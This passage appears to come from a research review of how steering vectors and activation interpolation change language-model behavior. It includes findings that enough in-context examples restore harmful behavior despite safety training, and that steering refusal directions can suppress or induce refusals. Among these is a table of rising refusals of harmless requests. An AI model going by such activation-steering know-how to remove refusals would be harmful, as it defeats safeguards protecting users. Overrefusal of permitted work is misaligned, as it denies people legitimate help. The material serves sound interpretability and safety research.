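| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.98 | 0.91 |
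| Gemma-2-9B | 0.97 | 0.97 |

Positive steering moved the learning curves toward fewer examples and negative steering moved them toward more, as the formula predicts.

In another task, Llama-3.1-8B had to label financial news as positive, neutral or negative, but the examples in the prompt used rotated labels. The steering vector pointed from the normal labels to the rotated ones. The language model needed many more examples than in the persona tests. The correlation was 0.96 for this task and 0.87 for traits that the language model already tends to express, such as an interest in science.

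These correlations are weaker evidence for the model than they look, because most of the strengths were only 0.1 apart, so predicting the ones left out mainly meant filling small gaps. Many of the measured probabilities were also close to 1, and any curve with the right plateaus will correlate well with such data. The result for N* is more informative because it concerns where the switch happens. Still, the formula can only make predictions about a persona that has already been measured. It also describes averages, so an individual prompt may switch well before or after N*.

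### Other explanations for the curves

A good fit does not show that language models perform Bayesian inference, because curves with no Bayesian basis can fit about as well. In *Bayesian scaling laws for in-context learning*, Arora, Jurafsky and colleagues (2024) derived a different Bayesian curve and compared it with three non-Bayesian ones. On seven instruction-tuned models with 1 to 405 billion parameters, all four curves had average errors between 16.0% and 16.8% of the typical value, and most of the differences were not statistically significant. In small models trained on artificial data, the Bayesian curve was better at predicting the rest of a learning curve from its first 5%, with an error of 4.9% compared with 6.2% for the best alternative.

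They also compared the base and instruction-tuned versions of Llama-3.1-8B. Instruction tuning lowered the fitted prior for harmful behavior, but enough examples still brought the behavior back. This agrees with Anil and colleagues' finding that safety training changes the starting level but not the learning rate. In the worked example, lowering b from −6 to −9 raises N* from 16 to 36, but the switch still occurs.

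Simple copying may explain part of the evidence term. In *Belief or Circuitry?*, Kowalyshyn, Duggan and colleagues (2026) arranged 16 words in a grid or a ring and gave Llama-3.1-8B long lists of the words visited on random walks. The model had to continue each list with a neighbor of the last word. Its accuracy grew with the length of the list, following a sigmoid of the same form, and the switching point for the grid came later when more of the list came from the ring. But a mechanism that looks up what followed the current word earlier would also need a longer list if fewer entries came from the grid. Other results suggested that the model does more than copy. For example, when the two kinds of walk were mixed equally, the activations contained both layouts at once, in separate sets of directions. Kowalyshyn and colleagues concluded that the model probably combines copying with a representation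 of the overall structure.

### Where adding the two effects fails

In Llama-3.1-8B, the log odds rose roughly linearly with steering strength only between −3 and 3 for the three "dark" personas and between −1.5 and 1.5 for the other two. Under the formula, a large enough m should bring the probability close to 100%, but much stronger steering moved it toward 50%, which is chance level for a yes/no question, even after many examples. *Why Steering Works* (2026) links the related loss of coherence to activations leaving the region in which the language model works normally. A later section covers collapse in more detail.

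Even at moderate strengths, the effect of steering can depend on the evidence. In *Same Answer, Different Future*, Li, Wu and colleagues (2026) gave language models records of coin tosses, steered them with a vector representing the difference between mostly-heads and mostly-tails records, and then added new tosses. If the effects of the vector and the new tosses add up, the vector should shift the log odds of heads by the same amount however many tosses follow. It did in Llama-3.1-8B, but in Qwen3.8-27B the shift grew with the number of new tosses. In Qwen3-8B, the vector did not change the immediate prediction, but it shifted the log odds by 1.0 to 2.3 after new tosses were added.

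The result also depends on how long the steering lasts. Li and colleagues tried adding the vector only at the last few positions of the record. After 16 new tosses, at most 12% of the vector's effect remained in Llama-3.1-8B and at most 24% in Qwen3-8B, compared with 42% and 43% of the effect of a genuine record. A neutral passage of the same length did not erase the vector's effect, so the new tosses were responsible. In these two models, brief steering therefore does not act like a lasting change to the prior. The larger Qwen3.8-27B kept 34 to 61% of the vector's effect, more than the 29% it kept from a genuine record.

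The number of examples is not always a good measure of evidence either. To an ideal observer, a list of 64 coin tosses and a summary of how many were heads are equally informative. Li and colleagues measured how much weight nine language models gave to each, relative to new tosses. The list had the same weight as 20 to 53 new tosses, depending on the model, and the summary had the same weight as 9 to 151. The parameters γ and q may therefore apply only to one way of presenting the examples.

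Some concepts have no steering direction that works. Steering had no clear effect on Microsoft's phi-4-mini in Bigelow and colleagues' tests, though they could not tell whether the cause was the language model or their way of making the vectors. *What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025) compares steering with prompting for several kinds of behavior. Steering scored 90.8 on personality traits, against 87.9 for prompting, but only 51.4 on imitating public figures, against 89.1 for prompting. Perhaps a vector can strengthen a disposition but cannot supply the knowledge needed to imitate a particular person.

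Other concepts vary in more than one way. *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* (2026) reports that when concepts form a two-dimensional grid, steering in a straight line distorts behavior, and that steering along the curved surface where the activations lie avoids this. In experiments with numbers, *The Shape of Beliefs* (2026) finds that the representations of an average and a spread do not combine by addition. A single term a·m is too simple for either setting.

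The persona tests leave a larger gap for open-ended answers, because they measured only the probability of a one-word answer. In *Stories in Space* (2026), Bigelow, Sarfati and colleagues came closer to open-ended answers by having Llama-3.1-8B read stories and rate their emotions after each sentence. The ratings rose and fell with the plot. Because the evidence in a passage depended so heavily on its content, they did not model it as a simple function of N. Steering toward sadness also raised the ratings for anger and lowered those for happiness, so it affected more than one concept and its complement.

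These results come from ratings rather than long replies, in which prompting and steering may diverge from one token to the next. *Steer Like the LLM* (2026) shows that a steering prompt's effect on activations varies considerably across token positions, whereas an ordinary steering vector adds the same amount at each one. Prompting and steering could therefore match on the first word but differ later in the paragraph.

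The evidence on larger language models is limited. Llama-3.1-70B also gave a correlation of 0.98 in the persona tests, but it adopted the personas after only a few examples, which leaves few values of N for checking the shape of the curve. Li and colleagues tested models with up to 397 billion parameters, but they could edit activations only in models with 32 billion or fewer.

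## Experiments that interpolate between the activations of two prompts

The Bayesian model predicts when behavior switches but does not describe what happens inside the network. Researchers can study this with interpolation experiments, which run a network's later layers on blends of the activations from two prompts. The activations at both endpoints come from real text, so the method does not depend on finding a good steering vector.

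### One pair of prompts

In the pair from Janiak and colleagues about the house at the end of the street, the most likely next token is "quiet" after the prompt ending in "very" and "a" after the one ending in "in". For each blend of the two first-layer activations, they recorded the final vector F(α) just before Qwen2-0.5B turns it into logits. They then calculated how far this output had moved, as a share of the total:

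relative distance = ‖F(α) − F(0)‖ / ‖F(1) − F(0)‖

The relative distance stays almost flat near α = 0, jumps somewhere in the middle and is almost flat again near α = 1. The two flat stretches are activation plateaus. A flat stretch only means that the output stays equally far from where it started, and the output could still be changing in ways that don't affect this distance. But the difference between the logits of the two competing tokens follows a similar curve, so the model's prediction also changes at the jump.

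Janiak and colleagues also tried three pairs with more similar endings, such as "a cloud of mist" and "a cloud of dust", and got curves that were close to straight lines. They concluded that similar prompts probably lie in the same stable region, their term for an area of activation space where the output hardly changes, while dissimilar prompts lie in different ones. But the curves may be nearly straight only because any smooth function looks straight over a short enough distance, and dividing by the total change hides how small that change was. The contrast between the two kinds of pairs was also weaker in the larger Qwen2 models, perhaps because these make more precise predictions even for similar prompts.

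### Model size, training and exceptions

To test the effect on a larger scale, Janiak and colleagues drew 1,000 pairs of unrelated ten-token passages from English books and ran them through Qwen2 and OLMo models of 0.5 to 7 billion parameters. They summarized each curve by its steepest slope. A straight line has a slope of 1 everywhere and a transition width of 0.8, while a curve that covers the middle 80% of its change at a slope of 10 has a transition width of 0.08. Measuring each pair separately avoids the smoothing that comes from averaging curves that switch at different points.

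In both families, the median of the steepest slope rose with model size. It also rose during training. OLMo models with random weights gave nearly straight curves, and OLMo-1B's curves stopped getting steeper earlier in training than OLMo-7B's. The increase during training agrees with Backour's comparison of trained and random networks.

Maps of a flat slice through activation space show the same development. Janiak and colleagues took the plane through three real activations and colored each point by which of the three outputs its own output most resembled. In an untrained OLMo-7B, the colors blend into one another. After training, they form solid patches with narrow borders, and in some slices a patch seems to split in two as training continues. Each patch contains a great many smaller regions, whose borders are where one of the network's gates changes sign. In the last layer of Qwen2-0.5B,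 which has 4,864 gates, hundreds or thousands changed sign between two prompts. This is a low estimate of the number of borders crossed, because it compares only the two endpoints and ignores the other 23 layers.

Janiak and colleagues saw similar results in GPT, Pythia, Phi and Llama models, but not in Google's Gemma. This exception may depend on the Gemma version or the method, since Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026), in *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs*, found plateaus in Gemma-2-9B when they rotated activations instead of moving them along a straight line.

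Llama models can also respond smoothly. *Where Should Diffusion Enter a Language Model?* (2026) describes a component that approximates the activations of Llama-3.1-8B at layer 3. The researchers moved from the true activation at α = 0 to the approximation at α = 1, then continued past it to α = 2. By α = 0.25, the most likely next token had changed in more than a quarter of cases. The remaining changes accumulated gradually, mostly before α = 0.75, with no sharp threshold. These figures are averages, so they could hide jumps at different points in individual cases. The endpoint was also an imperfect copy of the original activation, not the activation of a second prompt, so the path may not have led from one stable region to another.

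### Which parts of the network produce plateaus

When Janiak and colleagues inserted the blend after the seventh layer of Qwen2-1.5B instead of the first, the curves became smoother but still had a clear jump. This suggests that plateaus build up over the layers that follow the blend. Experiments on the 36-layer GPT-2 Large, which Nonaka (2026) reviews in *Activation Plateaus in Residual Networks*, also suggest this. The more layers between the blend and the measurement, the flatter the plateaus and the sharper the boundary. Early layers contributed somewhat more than late ones.

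The GPT-2 Large experiments also tested the attention and MLP blocks separately, by replacing the outputs of one kind with their average over all values of α so that they stayed constant along the path. Freezing the attention blocks in this way barely changed the curves, while freezing the MLP blocks removed the plateaus completely. Attention could also have produced plateaus, since it contains a softmax that levels off when one score is far above or below the others.

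The abrupt changes apparently don't require LayerNorm, an operation that rescales each vector before it enters a block. A version of GPT-2 Large without LayerNorm gave almost identical curves. However, that version was made by giving an ordinary GPT-2 extra training to work without LayerNorm, and a network that never had it might behave differently.

Inside the MLP blocks, the Jacobian was largest at the values of α where the output jumped, so the blocks stretch small differences most at the boundary and much less on either side. Each layer therefore pushes the blends toward one endpoint or the other and leaves fewer in between, much as squaring the odds did in the earlier toy network. Sign changes inside the MLPs, which create corners in the network's function, occurred everywhere but were somewhat more frequent at the boundary, relative to the distance traveled.

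Models newer than GPT-2 seem to work similarly. In *Language Model Activations Inhabit Privileged Error-Correcting Basins*, Finlayson, Pernice and colleagues (2026) studied Llama, OLMo 3 and Qwen3 models with 7 to 8 billion parameters and also attributed the effect mainly to the MLP blocks.

### Whether plateaus are a form of error correction

The study of plateaus began with a theory about noise. Many researchers think that language models represent concepts as directions in activation space, called features, and that a model has more features than its activations have dimensions, an arrangement called superposition. Since the directions cannot all be at right angles, each active feature produces faint false signals, or noise, along others. If a model calculates with features stored this way, it must suppress this noise before it builds up.

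In *Activation plateaus & sensitive directions in GPT2*, Heimersheim and Mendel (2024) reasoned that such a model should ignore small random disturbances. They rotated activations of GPT-2 small in random directions and measured how much the next-token probabilities changed. When they started from activations on real text, the probabilities barely changed until the rotation reached about 40 degrees, but when they started from random vectors with the same mean and covariance as real activations, the probabilities began to change immediately.

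This fits error correction, but Lawrence Chan gave a simpler explanation in a comment on the report. He argued that a model that performs well must give similar outputs for similar inputs, so we should expect plateaus around real activations with or without superposition. Heimersheim replied that this explains why a model should be insensitive to small changes, but not what mechanism makes it insensitive.

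Nonaka defines the plateau around an activation as the connected region whose outputs all lie within a chosen distance of that activation's output. Every continuous network has such regions, even an untrained one, so the existence of plateaus is weak evidence for error correction. Stronger evidence has to come from their size or shape.

**Sensitive directions.** The theory also predicts that an activation will leave the plateau sooner when pushed along a real feature than when pushed in a random direction, which spreads a little noise over many features. Heimersheim and Mendel found that GPT-2 responded sooner to pushes toward other real activations than to pushes toward random ones. *Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2* (Giglemiani, Petrova and colleagues, 2024) repeated the comparison 1,000 times. On average, the output changed fastest at step 41 for pushes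 toward a real activation and at step 52 for pushes toward a random one, with a standard deviation of about 10 steps in both cases.

The comparison was flawed. Lee and Heimersheim (2024) pointed out in *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2* that the random directions were not independent of the activation under test, because they were made by subtracting that activation from a random point. Heimersheim later added a note to the first report that this might explain most of the difference. Giglemiani and colleagues made their random directions the same way, so the same doubt applies to their result.

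**Pure directions and mixtures.** Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim designed a stricter test. If a model treats features specially, it should respond more readily to a push along one feature than to a push divided between two. They rotated an activation by an angle θ without changing its length and measured how far the second-to-last layer moved. The plateau "breaks" at the angle where the median response over 30 prompts reaches a set threshold. Suppose this happens at θ₁ for one direction and θ₂ for another. For a mixture of the two, with the angle φ setting the proportions, they fitted the exponent p in

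(sin θ · cos φ / sin θ₁)^p + (sin θ · sin φ / sin θ₂)^p = 1

If p = 2, only the size of the push matters, not how it is divided between the two directions. If p is greater than 2, a mixture of the directions needs a larger push to leave the plateau. When each direction alone leaves the plateau at the same angle, an equal mixture needs a sin θ that is 2^(1/2 − 1/p) times as large. The last column of the table gives this extra push for each measured exponent, all from Gemma-2-9B.

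| Type of direction | How to find it | Mean p (95% interval) | Extra push for an equal mixture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contrastive | Difference between prompts that vary in one concept | 2.42 (2.29–2.62) | 6% |
| SAE | Dictionary of directions learned from many activations | 2.28 (2.14–2.47) | 4% |
| MELBO | Search for the largest effect on a later layer | 2.21 (2.01–2.42) | 3% |
| Random difference | Average difference between random prompts | 2.05 (2.00–2.10) | 1% |
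| PCA | Directions in which activations vary most | 2.03 (1.94–2.12) | 1% |
| Random | Random vectors | 2.03 (2.00–2.07) | 1% |

The first three types are candidates for real features and the last three are controls. The random differences are an especially good control because they are made like the contrastive directions, except that the prompts in each pair share no concept. Contrastive directions also gave exponents above 2 in five other models, and at different layers and thresholds. Gradually rotating the contrastive directions toward random ones steadily lowered p from about 2.4 to 2.0.

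The difference is consistent but small. The extra push needed is 6%, compared with the 41% that would be needed if each direction had its own independent threshold. The difference may be small partly because the directions are imperfect. In a small artificial network with known features, the true directions gave exponents of 3 to 3.4, while directions slightly off target gave 2.3 to 2.6, close to the values in language models.

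Even so, Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim do not treat a high exponent as proof that a direction is a feature. In preliminary tests, a search for the directions with the highest exponents found some that did not otherwise behave like features. They also suggest other explanations for the plateaus. For example, real activations may lie on a curved surface with fewer dimensions than the full space, and the network may push stray activations back toward that surface.

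**Barriers between real activations.** Finlayson and colleagues followed circles through activation space and measured how strongly the layers stretch each part of the circle. On a circle through two real activations, they found a weakly stretched basin around each one and a strongly stretched barrier in between. Synthetic activations with the same mean and covariance as real ones also lay in weakly stretched areas, but usually in one shared basin with no barrier. The height of the barrier alone separated real pairs from synthetic ones with scores of 0.938 to 0.996, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

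These results differ from those of the GPT-2 experiments. In the newer models, the barriers between points distinguish real activations from well-made synthetic ones, but low sensitivity at a single point does not. The lengths of the vectors give more direct evidence that the network corrects synthetic activations. Real activations usually grow a little in each layer, while the synthetic ones shrank at many layers. Over successive layers, the growth of the synthetic activations approached that of real ones, as if the network were moving them toward more normal states. This evidence is still indirect, since two vectors can grow at the same rate in different parts of the space.

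### Whether the regions correspond to meanings

Janiak and colleagues found that similar prompts tend to share a stable region. If each region held one kind of meaning, a boundary between regions might mark a change of topic or intention. But their large-scale results are confounded by whether the two prompts in a pair end in the same token. In Qwen2-0.5B, the pairs with the straightest curves consistently did, while the pairs with the sharpest jumps ended in different tokens. One of the straight pairs combines a passage about someone striking up a tune with one about a sale of furniture, which have little in common except that both end in "the".

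We would expect this if the regions mainly reflected the last token. After a single layer, information from earlier words has had only one opportunity to reach the vector at that position. In these pairs, α = 1 also combines the last-token vector of the second prompt with the earlier words of the first, so it does not reproduce the second prompt. The three hand-picked pairs with similar meanings gave nearly straight curves even though they ended in different tokens, so the last token may not be the only factor, but three pairs are limited evidence.

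The form of an input can create a sharp division inside a model even where there is no division between concepts. *Categorical Perception in Large Language Model Hidden States* (Cacioli, 2026) measured distances between the activations for different numbers in six models. Numbers on opposite sides of 10 or of 100 were further apart than their sizes would predict. Comparable numbers around 15 showed no such gap, and neither did temperatures on either side of the line between cold and hot. The number of digits changes at 10, and in four of the six models the number of tokens changes too. The other two models, both versions of Llama-3, encode 9 and 10 as single tokens and still showed the effect, so it does not require a change in the number of tokens. These results are distances between activations rather than response curves.

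The importance of meaning may depend on the model. In *From Directions to Regions*, Shafran, Ronen and colleagues (2026) grouped 100 million activations into as many as 32,000 overlapping clusters, each with its own center and main directions of variation. In Llama-3.1-8B, most clusters covered a broad theme, such as movies. In Gemma-2-2B, more of them centered on a particular token, especially when there were many clusters. The clusters show where activations are common, so their borders need not match those of plateaus, where the output is stable.

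The clusters are still useful for steering models. Shafran and colleagues blended an activation x with a cluster's center μ, using (1 − α)x + αμ. In most settings, this worked better than adding a direction from a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a network that breaks activations down into a few directions from a large dictionary. Blending also has a natural endpoint that ordinary steering lacks, because α = 1 puts the activation exactly at the center.

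### From the next token to refusal

Most of these experiments change the vector at one position and measure the effect on one next token or on the activations that produce it. A change in the next token from "quiet" to "a" is very different from a decision to help with a dangerous request. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim included a refusal direction in their set of contrastive directions, but they used it only to measure changes inside the network, so we can't infer from their exponents when a model starts or stops refusing.

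An informal experiment on Gemma 3 27B examined the effect in longer text. It deserves little weight because it comes from a forum post that the site automatically rejected under its rule against AI-written work. The experimenters replaced the vector at layer 40 with blends of two prompts' activations and generated 30 tokens for each of 11 values of α. When they blended "The capital of France is" with a prompt asking for a description of a room, the model produced one list of capitals at every α from 0 to 0.5 and another of French landmarks at every α from 0.6 to 1. With another pair of prompts, the model wrote four versions of a story about a lighthouse keeper as α changed, including one in which the keeper was named Paris.

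In one of the post's controls, two factual prompts of the same type also produced a switch, at α = 0.5 to 0.6, which is evidence against the post's view that these flips are walls between types of response. The repeated word-for-word outputs also suggest greedy decoding, under which any change in the text has to be abrupt. Sampling many replies at each α would show whether the underlying probabilities change as suddenly. In another test, the vectors did not move toward the center of the nearest cluster during generation. This does not contradict the basins of Finlayson and colleagues, who studied movement from layer to layer instead of from token to token.

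Finlayson and colleagues provide the most direct link between activation geometry and a safety decision. In Llama 3 8B Instruct, they examined activations along a refusal direction computed with the difference-of-means method. Activations from refusals and from compliant replies fell into separate basins. Pushing the activation into the refusal basin at a single token position was enough to make the model refuse a harmless request. This is a case study of one direction in one fairly small model, and it shows that a push can cause refusal, which is less worrying than a push that removes it.

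## Experiments that increase the strength of a steering vector

Unlike interpolation, steering has no natural endpoint, so an experimenter can keep raising the strength m until the output breaks down. Some response curves rise steeply and level off, some rise gradually, and many rise and then fall. Others move opposite to the intended direction from the start or stay flat. The Bayesian model described earlier predicts a rise that levels off, so the other shapes need a different explanation.

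### A window between too little and too much

Liu (2026), in *Leverage Is Not Reach*, gives an explicit account for the simplest kind of steering vector. Each neuron in an MLP block adds some multiple of one fixed vector v to the residual stream. Liu increased this multiple artificially, replacing the residual-stream vector r with r + m·v. To make strengths comparable between models, Liu measures m against a budget:

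B = ‖r‖ / ‖v‖

At m = B, the added vector is exactly as long as the residual-stream vector. The dose in units of the budget is

g = m / B

The next block normalizes the sum before using it, which discards its length and keeps its direction. The effect of the push therefore depends on how far it has turned the residual stream toward v, which Liu measures by the cosine of the angle θ between them. Before steering, v is usually at nearly a right angle to r. The two vectors r and m·v then form the short sides of a right triangle, so

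cos θ = g / √(1 + g²)

This formula matched measurements in six architectures to two decimal places. cos θ grows almost in proportion to g at low doses and approaches 1 at high doses, where the later layers receive almost nothing except v.

The trigger is the value of cos θ at which the behavior switches, and the collapse ceiling is the value at which the output breaks down. According to Liu's control-window law, a neuron can control a behavior coherently if and only if the trigger is below the ceiling. If the output collapses at a dose of c budgets, the ceiling is c / √(1 + c²).

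For refusal, Liu found a typical trigger of about 0.45, which takes a dose of about 0.5 to reach. A model that collapses at 1.5 budgets has a ceiling of 0.83, which is above the trigger, so control is possible. If a model collapses at 0.31 budgets, its ceiling of 0.30 is below the trigger, and it breaks down before the behavior switches. The table shows the law's predictions for both models.

| Dose g | cos θ | Collapse at 1.5 budgets | Collapse at 0.31 budgets |
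|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.20 | Unchanged | Unchanged |
| 0.4 | 0.37 | Unchanged | Collapsed |
| 0.6 | 0.51 | Switched | Collapsed |
| 1.0 | 0.71 | Switched | Collapsed |
| 1.6 | 0.85 | Collapsed | Collapsed |

As Liu acknowledges, the law is close to a definition, because coherent control means that the behavior has switched and the output has not collapsed. The law is informative only if we can predict the two thresholds before steering.

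### Switching arithmetic and language

One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B affects which arithmetic operation the model performs. Given two numbers with a plus sign between them, the model added them at low doses and switched sharply to multiplying them at a cos θ of about 0.3 (a dose of roughly 0.3 budgets). The output began to break down at about 0.75, and Liu puts the ceiling at 0.84. The scoring only checked whether the answer equaled the sum or the product, so the sharp switch does not come from a judge's opinion of the text.

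Another neuron, in Qwen3-4B, switched replies from English to Chinese on all 12 test prompts. A third, in Qwen3.5-2B, had a higher trigger of about 0.6 and made the model declare simple sums "mathematically impossible".

Refusal changed more gradually, and often only partially. Its trigger of 0.45 is the steering strength at which the effect reached half its size, similar to the switching point defined earlier. The trigger varies with the layer and with how much of the reply the experimenter reads. A change of language is visible in the first token, while a change from adding to multiplying takes a few tokens to appear.

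A steering vector's effect at low strength may not predict its effect at high strength. Liu ranked 61 neurons by their gradient, which measures how much a tiny push changes the next token. The arithmetic neuron ranked last, although a larger push along the same vector reliably changed the operation. Extrapolating from the slope near m = 0 would have missed this effect.

### Predicting the thresholds

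Liu steered 24 random neurons in each of six models and recorded the dose at which the model collapsed, meaning that its text became too repetitive. The average collapse dose was 1.37 to 1.65 budgets in the five Qwen and Llama models, but only 0.31 in Gemma-3-4B. When Liu divided each dose by the model's average, all the curves followed the same steep drop, so collapse is itself an abrupt change.

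Gemma probably collapses at an unusually low dose because almost all the length of its residual stream vector is in a single dimension. A steering vector that is small compared with that length can still overwhelm the other dimensions, where much of the computation takes place. This does not explain the smaller differences between the other models. Across eight models, the correlation between how concentrated the length was in one dimension and the collapse dose was 0.67, which is not statistically significant for so few models.

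Liu then tested predictions on 15 safety-related neurons that had not been used to develop the law. Liu predicted each neuron's ceiling, and whether coherent control was possible, before steering it. The yes-or-no predictions were right for 11 neurons, but always answering "possible" would have been right for 10. The ceiling predictions were more useful, with an average error of 0.14 on the cosine scale, or about 0.07 excluding the last fifth of the layers. Predicting the trigger is the weak point, because Liu estimates it from the type of behavior rather than calculating it from the network.

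Two of the four wrong predictions concerned neurons in the final layers of Qwen models, where no dose that kept the output coherent had any effect, possibly because too few layers remained for the intervention to influence the output. Another concerned a neuron that seemed only to damage the output because an earlier test had used one large dose. Smaller steps revealed a range in which it worked. Two researchers who each test a single dose could therefore reach opposite conclusions about the same neuron.

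Gemma applies a further normalization after the MLP, which limits the effect of any one neuron. However strongly Liu activated a neuron, cos θ never exceeded 0.19. The text stayed coherent and the behavior didn't change, so this limit can also produce a flat curve. The limit applies to single neurons, and vectors averaged over many prompts can still change whether Gemma refuses a request.

### Why most probabilities rise and then fall

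*Towards Understanding Steering Strength* derives several curve shapes from the simplified network mentioned earlier. In this network, each concept is a fixed set of tokens, and the network has learned the probabilities in its training data perfectly. The steering vector is the difference between the mean activation on contexts that belong to the target concept and the mean activation on contexts that do not.

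Let M(z) be the average log-probability of token z after the first kind of context minus its average after the second. Steering with strength m then changes the probability of z to

p_m(z) ∝ p_0(z) · exp(m·M(z))

Differentiating shows how each token responds to slightly more steering:

dp_m(z)/dm = p_m(z) · [M(z) − average of M]

A token's probability rises as long as its M is above the average, which weights each token by its current probability. Steering moves probability toward tokens with a high M, so the average rises until it exceeds the M of every token except those with the highest M. The following invented example has three tokens and joy as the target concept.

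| Strength m | "the" (M = 0) | "happy" (M = 2) | "ecstatic" (M = 3) | Both joyful words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90% | 9% | 1% | 10% |
| 1 | 51% | 38% | 11% | 49% |
| 2 | 9% | 50% | 41% | 91% |
| 3 | 0.8% | 31% | 69% | 99.2% |
| 5 | 0.003% | 6% | 94% | 99.997% |

The probability of "happy" peaks just before m = 2, and "ecstatic" then overtakes it, while the combined probability of the two words keeps rising along an S-shaped curve. The theorems show that the same pattern holds in general for the simplified network. The probability of most tokens has a single peak, tokens outside the target concept peak earlier than those inside it, and the total probability of the target concept always increases.

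Any steering also makes the network's predictions worse on average, because the unsteered network predicts its training data as well as possible. Close to m = 0, the error increases by ½·m² times the average variance of M, so doubling a small m roughly quadruples the increase. In a real transformer, the error eventually levels off as m grows, because normalization makes the logits approach values that depend only on the steering vector and not on the prompt. Liu describes the same saturation for single neurons.

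The paper tests these predictions on eleven models, with 12 target concepts such as joy, evil and mathematics. At each strength m, the researchers sampled 32 completions of 12 prompts, and another model judged whether the concept was present. The share of completions with the concept mostly followed an S-shaped curve as the strength increased, but it sometimes dropped where punctuation marks became the most probable tokens and the text degenerated. The error on a million tokens of web text was U-shaped around m = 0 and leveled off at high strengths, as predicted.

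The theory guarantees only that tokens from the target concept become more likely. A reply that repeats "ecstatic" 50 times would meet that guarantee, but few people would call it joyful. So to find out whether stronger steering produces more of a behavior, we need to score whole replies.

### Trait scores for 50 behaviors

*Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts* (Bas and Novak, 2025) measured such scores in its comparison of steering with prompting, mentioned earlier. Bas and Novak made steering vectors for 50 behaviors, including personality traits, writing styles and imitations of public figures, and added them at layer 15 of Llama-3.1-8B with strengths from 1 to 20. GPT-4.1 rated each reply from 0 to 100 for the target trait, for coherence and for relevance to the question.

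The average trait score rose with steering strength, peaked at low to moderate strengths, and then declined. Coherence and relevance fell throughout and approached zero at the highest strengths. Getting the strongest expression of a trait therefore meant losing some quality. A few behaviors, mostly involving formatting or style, continued to benefit from stronger steering, presumably because features such as double spaces between words don't require the text to make sense.

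The peak also depends on how the experimenter makes the vector. For a vegan persona, vectors made from few examples worked best at low strengths, while those made from more examples could be used at higher strengths. The results give no clear ranking of behaviors, because the paper's claim conflicts with its averages. It reports that steering toward social types such as pirates reached higher peaks than steering toward personality traits, but the averages are 67.1 for social types and 90.8 for personality traits.

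Refusal rates can follow the same inverted U. In *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders*, He, Wang and colleagues (2026) added a refusal-related feature to the activations of Qwen3-1.7B and Qwen3-4B. On three sets of harmful requests, the refusal rate peaked at strengths of about 0.3 to 0.5, on their scale, and fell almost to zero at higher strengths. At a strength in the peak range, Qwen3-4B refused 95% of the harmful requests in one set, up from 69%, but it also refused 52% of the harmless requests, up from 3%.

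He and colleagues counted a reply as a refusal if it contained a phrase such as "I'm sorry" or "I cannot", so nonsense without such a phrase counted as a non-refusal. The falling side of this curve therefore does not show that strong steering made the models helpful to attackers. Pushing the activations along a random feature also brought the measured refusal rate close to zero, which suggests that much of the decline occurred because the models' output broke down into nonsense. The rising side is less ambiguous, although a reply that apologizes and then answers would still count as a refusal.

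### Refusing harmful and harmless requests

Some refusal curves are much more gradual. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) made 11 refusal directions from different kinds of request that a model might reasonably decline. The requests were harmful, were incomplete, asked for something a language model cannot do, or treated the model as a human being. The directions differed considerably, and some pairs were nearly perpendicular.

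All the directions were scaled to the same length and added to the activations of Gemma-2-9B at four strengths. A classifier then labeled the replies to 100 harmful and 100 harmless requests as refusals or answers. The table gives, for four of the directions, the share of harmless requests that Gemma refused.

| Source of the direction | m = 10 | m = 30 | m = 60 | m = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Requests treating the model as human | 24% | 38% | 66% | 97% |
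| Incomplete requests | 20% | 38% | 47% | 88% |
| General harmful requests | 25% | 59% | 99% | 100% |
| Requests for professional advice | 29% | 82% | 100% | 100% |

The values in the first row change almost linearly with m, while those in the last row change mostly between m = 10 and m = 30 and then level off. Both cases use the same model, test requests and length of added vector, so the shape of the curve must depend on the vector's direction.

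Refusals of harmful requests, by contrast, were already at 89 to 97% at m = 10 for all 11 directions, and raising m to 100 added at most 10 percentage points. Nearly all the additional refusals were therefore unwanted. Both refusal rates rose with m, so the control is roughly monotonic, but the share of requests that Gemma handled correctly fell from more than 80% to about half.

The left end of these curves is uncertain. Joad and colleagues chose the requests so that the unsteered model would refuse half of each group. If it did, weak steering reduced refusals of harmless requests from 50% to about 25%. But for Llama-3-8B, they report unsteered refusal rates of 44% for harmful requests and 26% for harmless ones. The apparent improvement in Gemma may therefore come from an inconsistent baseline.

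They also steered with directions made from SAE features, and describe the resulting increase in refusals as monotonic. This fits most of their Gemma results, but several of their Llama results contradict it. When the strength rose from 1.0 to 1.2, Llama refused fewer harmful requests for 7 of the 11 directions. Most of the drops were small, but the direction made from incomplete requests had a drop from 97% to 77%. With the direction made from requests about crime, Llama at a strength of 1.2 refused 98% of the harmless requests and only 59% of the harmful ones. Simple collapse does not easily explain this, since it would probably reduce refusals of harmless requests too.

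### Inputs that respond in reverse

Steering can increase a behavior on average while decreasing it on many individual inputs. *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors* (Tan, Chanin et al., 2024) tested Llama-2-7B and Qwen-1.5-14B on 40 sets of multiple-choice questions about behaviors and opinions, using seven steering strengths from −1.5 to 1.5. At each strength, the paper measured the logit of the answer that fits the behavior minus the logit of the other answer. It then fitted a straight line to the results for each question and used the slope to measure steerability.

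An input is anti-steerable if its slope is negative, meaning that more steering produces less of the behavior. Every set contained some anti-steerable questions, and in several sets they made up almost half. For some behaviors the typical slope was close to zero, so steering had little effect. A plot of the average can hide these differences between inputs. Suppose that each unit of steering raises the logit difference by 1 on 60% of inputs and lowers it by 0.5 on the other 40%. The average rises by 0.4 per unit, which would make steering look reliable.

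The slope often depended on whether the fitting answer was labeled A or B, or whether it was "Yes" or "No", even though Tan and colleagues had balanced these labels when making the vectors. In some sets, these superficial differences accounted for much of the variation between questions, but in others most of it remained unexplained.

The activations used to make a vector can partly predict these problems. Braun (2025), in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, studied 36 of these behaviors in Llama-2-7B and found that steering was more reliable when the activation differences averaged into the vector pointed in similar directions, and when the vector clearly separated activations that fit the behavior from those that did not. Braun concludes that steering becomes unreliable when a single direction is a poor approximation of how the model represents a behavior.

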